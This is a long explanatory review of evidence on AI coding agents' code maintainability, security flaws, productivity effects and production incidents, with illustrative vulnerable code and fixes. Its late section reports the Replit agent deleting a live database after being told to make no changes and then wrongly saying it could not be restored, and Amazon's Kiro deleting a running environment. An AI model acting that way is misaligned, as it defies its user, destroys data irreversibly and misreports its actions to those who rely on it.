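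The agents' files received 1,543 later commits and the human files 1,695. In the first month, the agents' files received only about half as many commits as the human files, but the gap then narrowed. Changes to the agents' files were also smaller. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to the agents' files (181 fixes) and 16.8% of commits to the human files (284 fixes). New features were the most common reason to change an agent's file. Rahman and colleagues found earlier that code from supervised agents lasts at least as long as human code, which is consistent with these results.

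These figures are evidence against a heavy maintenance burden, at least in the first six months. But Sawada and colleagues warn that developers may be avoiding code they don't understand, or may not be using it. They also did not match the files by type, so people may have given agents simpler files that rarely need fixing.

People made 83% of the later commits to the agents' files. This may overstate how much of the work they did by hand, because the researchers identified agents by account name, so a developer who ran an agent under their own name would count as human. For the same reason, agents may have written some of the "human" files, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

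In *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan a larger comparison. They intend to have agents redo fixes that people made before 2021, then compare technical debt in the two versions across many releases. Despite its title, the September paper has no results, because it is a registered report, which sets out hypotheses and methods before the work begins. The plan relies mainly on static metrics, so it could miss the kind of change in error handling that mattered in CodeThread.

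### People changing code written with AI

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), the only randomised experiment on people maintaining AI-assisted code, found no harm. It recruited 151 participants, nearly all professional programmers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a Java recipe-finding website, about half with AI assistants and half without. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

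The second group took about as long whether or not the first programmer had used AI. Test coverage, how productive they felt, and CodeHealth, a score that combines more than 25 signs of code that is hard to understand, also did not differ significantly. Another analysis suggested a small improvement in CodeHealth when the first programmer was a regular AI user. The typical AI user had finished the first phase about 31% faster, and these results suggest that the time saved did not create extra work for the next programmer.

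The experiment was too small to rule out a modest increase in maintenance effort. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting one of a fifth. It would probably have missed an effect as modest as CodeThread's five-point drop. About half the participants worked in several sittings, so many of the times are their own estimates. The results include only people who finished, so anyone who gave up on confusing code would be missing.

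The first phase wasn't randomized either. Participants worked the way they preferred, so the AI code came from programmers who liked AI. The tools also date from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and a programmer who accepts suggestions while writing probably understands the code better than one who receives a finished patch. The study is good evidence that AI help doesn't automatically make code harder for the next person to work on, but much weaker evidence about code that nobody read.

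### Newer models and clean-up

Each of these studies used models that have since been replaced, and none included GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models. In SlopCodeBench, OpenAI's models improved, with erosion falling from 73% for GPT 5.2 Codex to 64% for GPT 5.3 Codex, 51% for GPT 5.4 and 49% for GPT 5.5. Erosion rose for Anthropic's models, from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 75% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for Opus 4.7. A newer model can solve harder tasks without writing tidier code, so its effect on maintainability has to be measured separately.

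Developers can also ask for cleaner code, or have agents tidy up afterwards, as the OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand does. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%, below the average for the human projects, and its verbosity from 32% to 21%, close to the human average. The code still tended to get worse at about the same rate from checkpoint to checkpoint. But at the agents' average rate of growth, the 28-point drop in erosion offsets about ten checkpoints.

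The cleaner code did not work better, though. GPT 5.5 passed every test at 29 checkpoints with the ordinary prompt and at 18 with the prompt against bad habits. The extra instructions may have distracted the model, or the metrics may measure tidiness that doesn't help with the next change. CodeThread found that complexity did not predict failure, which fits the second explanation.

Orlanski and colleagues did not test a separate clean-up between features, which might work better because the agent would have only one job at a time. It also carries a risk, because cleaning up code means refactoring it, and agents building on agent code lost the most on refactoring.

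### If repairs become cheap

A higher maintenance burden matters less if agents do the maintenance cheaply. In CodeThread, the average success rate dropped from 51% to 46%, so an agent would need about 2.2 attempts per successful change instead of 2.0, if attempts were independent. If each attempt costs $5 and takes someone ten minutes to check, at $100 an hour, the extra cost is about $5 per change. The agent's share of that cost will shrink as models get cheaper.

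This assumes someone notices every failure. If each failure instead reaches customers and costs $500, the same drop adds about $27 per change, or $2,700 over a hundred changes. Better checks reduce that figure, but cheaper models don't.

Periodically rewriting a program instead of maintaining it has the same problem. The agents in CodeThread also rewrote working functions, and their versions passed the existing tests but handled bad input and errors differently. Each rewrite can introduce more such changes, so an owner who plans to replace a program every year needs more thorough tests of bad input and errors than one who keeps the old code.

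## Whether agent-written code is secure enough for production

Users usually send a program bad input by accident, and most of it does little harm, but an attacker looks for the input that does the most. Ordinary tests check that a program does what its users want, while security depends on what the program must not do, and few projects have a complete list of that.

### A download that passes its tests

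Suppose the online shop lets customers download their invoices, and an agent writes this function along with a test:

```
INVOICES = Path("/srv/shop/invoices")

def download(name):
    return (INVOICES / name).read_bytes()

def test_download():
    assert download("1042.pdf").startswith(b"%PDF")
```

The test passes, and customers who click on an invoice get it. But the file name comes from the customer's browser, where anybody can change it. In a file path, `..` means the folder above, so a request for `../config/passwords.txt` returns a file from the shop's configuration folder. A name that begins with a slash can also reach files outside the invoices folder, because Python then ignores that folder. Programmers call this flaw path traversal.

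One tempting repair is to delete every `../` from the name. An attacker can get around it by sending `....//config/passwords.txt`, because deleting the `../` in the middle leaves a new `../` behind. A sounder repair works out the final location and then checks it:

```
def download(name):
    path = (INVOICES / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(INVOICES):
        raise PermissionError("outside the invoices folder")
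    return path.read_bytes()
```

A fuzzer could test this version with thousands of odd file names and would still miss the other hole, which lets a customer who owns invoice 1042 request 1043.pdf and read a stranger's name and address. The function returns a real invoice from the right folder, so the output looks correct. To close this hole, the code has to identify the customer and check that the invoice belongs to them, and a request for a download button would probably mention neither step.

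An ordinary bug in one feature usually leaves the others working, but a single security hole can expose all the data a program can reach. If a program needs a check like this one in 20 places, and an agent has an independent 95% chance of getting each right, it has only a 36% chance of getting all 20 right.

### Benchmarks that score function and security separately

In *BaxBench*, models write web application backends for 392 tasks. Functional tests check whether each program works, and attacks written by security experts check whether it can be broken into. In the original results, which cover models that are now old, the best model, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

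In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. Each feature had originally contained a security flaw that programmers later fixed. The researchers removed each feature and had agents rewrite it from a description of what it should do. Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-agent scaffold, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. About four in five of its working solutions therefore had a security flaw.

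One task involved Django's function for checking passwords. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned at once in that case, which would let an attacker discover which usernames exist by timing the replies. An ordinary test would pass both versions because they return the same correct answer.

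The largest of these benchmarks is *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026). It turns each of 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages into three tasks, in which an agent writes the affected functions, whole files or a larger part of the project. The task descriptions never mention security. The six agents tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and safe for 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest on the combined measure.

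In one task, the agent had to read settings from an uploaded archive. The settings were written in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 used a common Java library's default reader, which lets a file specify which program objects to create. An attacker can use this to make the server do things its owner never intended. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader and passed both sets.

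Agents failed longer tasks more often, but their code was no less secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding structure, which makes it easier to repeat the original mistake, while an agent writing a whole module chooses its own checks.

A successful attack proves that code is unsafe, but code that passes every test may still be vulnerable to attacks the tests don't cover. These benchmarks therefore tend to overstate how much of the code is safe. Every security test in SusVibes was checked by hand to avoid overly narrow tests like some of those in SWE-bench.

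### Whether newer models close the gap

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI code, runs commercial agents on its own version of SusVibes. The table shows results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code.

| Model | Works | Works and is safe | Safe share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
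| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

The Sonnet and Opus scores come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026). The Fable 5.1 figures come from Haynes's *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026), and the newest model's figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*.

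Newer models clearly write safer code. The share of code that both works and is safe more than tripled between Claude Opus 4.6, which Endor Labs tested in March 2026, and Fable 5.1, whose results it published in September. Fable 5.2 did not improve on that. Fable 5.2's lower share of working code probably has little to do with skill, because Endor Labs threw out 63 of its solutions after finding that the model had recalled the published fix from training. Those exclusions also make the last column hard to compare across the Fable models.

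Memorization can also make a model's code less secure. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability.

Results also depend on the scaffold the model runs in. Endor Labs found that 29% of Fable 5's solutions were both working and secure in Cursor, compared with 19% in Claude Code.

### Whether asking for secure code helps

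Asking agents for secure code used to help little. The agents in SusVibes already had a general reminder to consider security. Also telling Claude Sonnet 4 exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the model instead had to pick the likely flaws from a list, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57% to 50%. The model picked about seven types of flaw per task, and even for the secure solutions, it missed about a third of the relevant types.

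Newer models respond better to a request for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task asking for code that was secure as well as functional, the share of solutions that were both rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3, while the share that worked hardly changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The sentence is worth adding to any request, but even with it, more than half of the solutions didn't work or weren't secure.

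Such results depend heavily on the tasks, so no single rate describes how often agents write insecure code. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which used a different set of 48 tasks, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote code that was both working and safe 86.7% of the time without being asked for security. When it was asked, its code was safe more often but worked less often, and the share that was both rose only to 87.9%.

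Haynes calculates that Fable 5.1 produced safe solutions for about $10 each, but that the run created about $7,800 of human review, because some patches still fail and nobody can tell which are safe without reading them all. The benchmark has about 200 tasks, so writing the code cost roughly $750, a tenth as much as checking it. Haynes works for Endor Labs, which sells automated alternatives to that review.

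### Agents compared with people

These benchmarks don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. SusVibes contains only features that a programmer got wrong on the first attempt, so the original programmers would score zero on it. An agent that makes 12% of them safe does better than those programmers, although other programmers might have done better still. This selection also makes the failure rates much higher than they would be for ordinary code, most of which never handles passwords or strangers' files.

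Comparisons from real projects are scarce, and many come from companies with something to sell. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests in December 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Most of those were not security problems, and people may have used AI for different kinds of change. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on tests by Veracode, a security vendor, in which Claude and GPT-6 models did best, but a ranking of models doesn't show whether people would have done better.

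The choice of framework may matter more for security than the choice of agent. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and administrator controls, and left the security decisions to them. They ran 33 attacks on the resulting applications and concluded that the overall scores mostly reflected the framework. If a framework blocks an attack by default, the application has that protection no matter who writes the rest of the code.

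### Two cases of an open database

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written a line of its code. Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anybody could read and change the site's whole database, including about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and private messages.

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a database service that browsers can contact directly, using a key that anyone can find in the web page. The key is harmless if the database has row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, but Moltbook hadn't turned this on. The site fixed the problem within hours of Wiz reporting it.

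The same control was missing or too weak in many applications made with Lovable, a service that builds websites from prompts. In 2025 Matt Palmer, an engineer at its competitor Replit, helped scan 1,645 Lovable applications and found that 170, or about 10%, exposed data to strangers. There is no comparable scan of handwritten sites, so the 10% doesn't show that AI made the problem worse.

In both cases the applications worked. A builder who logs in and sees the right data can't tell from that alone that a stranger would see it too. Sending one request without logging in would have revealed the problem, so it was much easier to find than most flaws.

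### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The same models are also good at finding flaws in existing code. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Since April, through its Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used its strongest models to search open-source software. They have found serious flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL, human-written projects that experts had examined for years.

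The fixes have come much more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers. The counts come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it traces to Anthropic.

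The figure of 217 understates how many flaws have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws that projects have since patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site, explains that the 217 are the ones whose ledger entry also has the status "fixed". The 629 is the better measure of repairs, but it is only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported.

The backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in September the ledger held about 2,300 reported flaws and Anthropic counted 421 as patched. Over the next eight weeks, maintainers therefore received roughly 2,800 more reports and patched about 200 flaws. At that rate, clearing the existing reports would take more than three years even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports will never need a fix, so the real backlog is smaller.

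Models can find candidate vulnerabilities with little human time, but every later step needs a person. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says this human review limits the speed of the whole process. It also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything.

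That moves the work of checking onto the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published so far, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. The other nine were still pending. The 94.2% figure doesn't contradict this, because it covers only findings that a firm had reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the figure counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Severity ratings add to the work. Among the flaws that had both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. Since October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues.

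Writing a security fix is harder than it looks. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious vulnerabilities. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing something else in the program. They often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The researchers chose unusually complex flaws, so the models may do better on simpler ones.

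A smaller effort, KIberblick, suggests that careful checking is worthwhile. It uses AI to search for flaws and confirms each one with a working demonstration before reporting it. By its own figures, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. Checking each flaw limits how many it can report.

The gap between finding security flaws and fixing them narrows when a team searches its own code, because the people who read the findings can also change the program, as in Bun's AI security reviews. A different model may review code better than a copy of the model that wrote it. Wu and colleagues found that the best of six agents solved 113 of their 450 tasks safely, but that 198 were solved safely by at least one of the six. A reviewing model would have to recognize the safe version every time to gain all 85 additional tasks, and none of the agents produced a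 safe version for the other 252.

### What machines can check and what people have to decide

Functional tests alone do not justify shipping agent-written code that handles other people's data. How much more checking a team needs depends on the type of flaw. The table shows, for several types of flaw, how often the six agents in the October benchmark wrote code that both worked and was secure.

| Type of flaw | Working and safe | What a safe program has to get right |
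|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 34.3% | Staying inside the memory it is using |
| Paths and files | 24.3% | Keeping a file name inside its folder |
| Injection | 23.9% | Never running a user's text as a command |
| Access control | 18.3% | Who may do what |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | Which addresses the server may contact for a user |
| Information exposure | 0.7% | Which data each person may see |

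The rules for preventing memory errors, unsafe file names and injected commands are nearly the same in every program, so tools can check much of this code automatically. Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors, a fuzzer can try strange file names, and a scanner can look for places where a user's text reaches a command. Agents also get these rules right more often without help, because the checks are part of writing careful code. With the one-sentence reminder, the three models that benefited reached about 50% on memory errors and file paths.

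The reminder hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery. Whether a response gives away too much depends on what the organization has promised its customers, which is seldom in the code. Somebody has to work it out through threat modelling, which means listing what is worth protecting, who might want it and how they could reach it. For the invoices, the list would include customers' addresses, a curious customer and guessable invoice numbers. The shop might then let only the buyer and its own accountants open an invoice.

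Once a shop has decided that customers may see only their own invoices, it is easy to write a test that logs in as one customer and requests another customer's invoice. An agent can write the same test for every page that shows customer data and run all of them on each change. A model can also suggest threats that the shop has overlooked. But it can't determine whether the delivery company should see the invoice too, and if nobody at the shop has considered the question, the code will allow or deny access without anyone having decided which is right.

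## Whether agents speed up delivery and how they fail in production

Agents mainly shorten the time spent writing code. If a feature controls who may see an invoice, someone still has to decide who that is, read the patch that enforces the decision and release it to customers. How much sooner customers get the feature depends on how much of the wait was spent writing code, and on whether the extra code slows down the people who handle it afterwards.

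### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known measurement found that AI made developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. The study ran from February to June 2025, when the usual tools were the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so its result is now dated.

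Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

The setting explains much of the result. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. Developers with that experience often know which file to open as soon as they read the bug report, so an agent's search saves them little time. They also have to tell the agent things they never needed to write down, then check its code against the project's strict standards. In an invented example, a two-hour task consists of an hour of writing code and an hour of testing, documentation and review. AI halves the writing time but adds 20 minutes of prompting and waiting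 and 33 minutes of checking and correcting, so the task takes 143 minutes, or 19% longer.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or to later models.

### Why the follow-up became unreliable

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR writes these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where a minus sign means time saved.

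METR considers the figures a poor guide because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

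A study can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. If AI cuts the time for nine tasks out of ten by 5% and for the tenth by 90%, the average saving is 13.5%. If a developer withholds the tenth task, the measured saving is 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

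A re-analysis of METR's public data estimated an overall time saving of about 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them more than about an hour, and 5% on the others. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger difference, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is real, developers have some idea of which tasks suit AI, and the tasks they held back were probably the ones with the largest savings.

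### What METR has measured since

METR has tried cheaper methods, including having a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven METR staff from January 2026 and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand (METR, 2026). The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which the researcher who ran the analysis treats as a rough upper limit.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain was 1.4 to 2 times on three questions about the value of their work. Speed can increase more than value because people also use AI for low-value jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR employees, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

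METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) avoids the problem of developers reluctant to work without AI by giving it to everyone. Participants spent eight hours speeding up a script that adjusts a model's training, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 users matched the Opus users' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not compare either group with people working without AI. It also covered only one task, with an easily measured result, which is the kind of task agents do best.

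The later evidence makes it likely that agents now save developers time on individual tasks, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

### Why faster coding can delay a feature

Suppose a feature for the online shop takes five working days to reach customers, two of which go on writing the code. If a share *s* of the time goes on a step that becomes *g* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

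1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

With *s* = 0.4 and *g* = 4, the feature arrives 1.43 times as fast, in 3.5 days. Even if the code took no time, the other work would still take three days.

That assumes the other steps take as long as before, but review usually has a queue. Suppose the shop's reviewers can handle 25 changes a week and developers submit 20. If changes arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard model of queues puts the average time for waiting and review at

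1 / (25 − 20) = 0.2 weeks

or one working day. If agents let the developers submit 24 changes a week, the average becomes 1 / (25 − 24), a whole week.

| Stage | Before agents | Faster coding, 20 changes a week | Faster coding, 24 changes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 2 days | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| Waiting for review and review | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Testing | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
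| Waiting for release | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | 5 days | 3.5 days | 7.5 days |

In the last column, the team delivers 20% more changes, but each one reaches customers two and a half days later than before agents. If the team submits more than 25 changes a week, the review queue grows without limit. The team can add reviewers, submit less or stop reviewing some changes. If it can review 30 changes a week, waiting and review take less than a day, even with 24 changes a week.

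A company's total output can therefore rise much less than its code does. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies an overall gain of more than two times for individual researchers. In the simplest version of the model in METR's note, the overall gain is

U = M^β

where *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the weight of coding in the job. With *M* = 8 and coding as a third of the work, *U* is exactly 2.

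### From code to finished software

Two large studies tracked the extra code through the later steps of delivery. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers, before and after they adopted AI tools, with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, including agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.3 times as many releases.

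Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This elasticity measures how well extra machine-written code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next step, where zero means not at all. In a simplified case where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code at this elasticity raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

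The study did not measure quality directly. In four app stores, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. Two university research programmes funded part of the work, and Microsoft, which sells Copilot, supplied some of the data.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies using records of code, task lists and calendars up to March 2026. After a company adopted agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks rose slightly, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, had more comments and more often led to revisions. Tasks did not seem to have become bigger, so a change in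 task size probably did not hide a gain.

The estimates differ partly because Chen and Stratton measure whole companies, where some people hardly use the agents, while Demirer and colleagues follow individual adopters, mostly in public projects. Chen and Stratton received grants from Stripe, Harvard and Schmidt Sciences. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, provided their data and checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

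### Throughput and stability

DORA, a Google research group, surveys technology workers every year about how often they release software and how often releases fail. Its 2025 survey covered nearly 5,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. TechTarget reports that the survey no longer linked AI use with slower delivery but still linked it with less stable releases. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) describes AI as amplifying an organization's existing habits. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the instability.

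DORA's later *Balancing AI tensions* gives one reason the time savings disappear. It describes developers who use the time they save on writing code to check what the AI wrote, while their reviewers face much larger changes. DORA's May 2026 report found that productivity dips for one to three months before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

The most alarming figures come from *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) by Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring and guiding engineering work. The report analyses two years of records from 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, developers completed 34% more tasks and merged 16% more pull requests, but bugs per developer rose by 54%, monthly production incidents by 58%, and incidents per pull request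 by 243%. The median time in review was more than five times as long, and 31% more pull requests were merged without review.

The reported 243% rise in incidents per pull request doesn't fit the other figures. If monthly incidents rose by 58% and pull requests by 16%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. With 58% more incidents, a 243% rise in the same teams would require the number of pull requests to have fallen by more than half. The mismatch could arise if the averages cover different sets of teams, or if a few teams had very few pull requests. The 58% rise in monthly incidents is safer to rely on. Pull requests also grew by 51% in size, so the teams changed roughly 76% more lines, and incidents per changed line may have fallen slightly. But customers are affected by the total number of incidents, which rose.

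None of this establishes that AI caused the incidents. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) points out that Faros AI did not trace incidents to particular changes, and that teams that adopted AI quickly may also have been under more pressure to deliver. Much else changed over the two years in which AI use grew, and Faros AI left out measures without a statistically significant link to AI use. Agents had opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests by themselves, so the figures describe developers working with AI, not unattended agents. In dotnet/runtime, where people reviewed the agent's work, the team reverted the agent's merged changes about as rarely as everyone else's.

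Faros AI found the same decline in teams with strong engineering practices, whereas DORA expects such teams to benefit most. DORA relies on what people report, and Faros AI can't separate the effects of AI use from other changes over time, so neither settles whether strong practices protect teams.

*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated test runs from August. Projects' main versions were passing their checks more often after a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures sooner, but most teams were still not shipping faster because unfinished work had piled up. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells the service that runs such tests. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to the increase in merged changes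 by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo releases.

### The autumn 2026 surveys

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders in which 81% said their organization had suffered a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months, and 79% said they released software no faster than before AI. The leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. The research firm Coleman Parkes ran the survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

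The 81% figure is a poor measure of how risky the code is. The respondents worked at large companies with complex, mission-critical software. If such a company has 100 incidents in six months and each has only a 2% chance of involving AI, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The debugging figure has no pre-AI baseline, and it is the managers' estimate of other people's time. The answer about release speed is more useful because leaders can check it against their own calendars and it agrees with Chen and Stratton.

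Atlassian, which sells the task tracker Jira, found that the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved over that year, so developers may have become better at judging the savings, or may now be comparing them with last year's tools instead of with working without AI. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, also reported pressure on reviewers and worries about reliability, according to Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

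### Three failures with different causes

Survey questions about AI-linked incidents mix several kinds of failure. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and posting about it on X. After he told the agent to make no more changes, it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he was able to restore it with Replit's rollback function.

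That loss happened not through a fault in the application's code but because the agent had permission to delete live data and the only safeguard was an instruction in a conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones, so a mistaken command could destroy only test data.

Amazon had a similar failure in December 2025, when a service that shows cloud customers their costs went down for 13 hours in one region of China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that Kiro had deleted and recreated the environment the service ran in. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that any tool, or a person, could have done the same. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the access controls, but its explanation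 is compatible with the newspaper's, since the agent chose a drastic repair and the permissions allowed it. A person with those permissions might have hesitated, but requiring a second approval for destructive commands would have stopped either of them.

A much larger Amazon outage, in October 2025, came from ordinary automation. According to Amazon's published account, one copy of a program that updates the network addresses of its DynamoDB database service fell behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no addresses. Each copy worked as intended, and the fault appeared only with unusual timing. Amazon's account mentions no AI agent, so an outage at a company that uses agents is not in itself evidence against them.

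Restricting an agent's permissions protects against harmful actions, but review and testing are needed to help catch faults in the code it writes. For example, Bun's live updating broke because a translated line disappeared from release builds, which no restriction on the agents' permissions would have prevented.

### What production adds to the tests

Here is another version of the online shop's refund function:

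```
def refund(order_id, amount):
    order = db.load(order_id)
    if order.refunded + amount <= order.paid:
        payments.send(order.customer, amount)
        order.refunded += amount
        db.save(order)
```

The function adds up earlier refunds before paying, so it would pass a property test that issues refunds one after another. In production, two employees may each approve a €30 refund on the same €50 order at once. Both copies of the function load an order with no refunds yet, both checks succeed, and the shop pays out €60. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second refund wait until the first has finished.

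The function can also fail halfway. If the refund goes through but the database connection drops before the last line runs, the shop has no record of it. An employee who sees the error and tries again pays the customer twice. To prevent this, the shop can send a unique key with each refund so that the payment company ignores repeated requests. The key has to stay the same when somebody retries. If an agent generates a new key on each call, the shop could still pay the customer twice.

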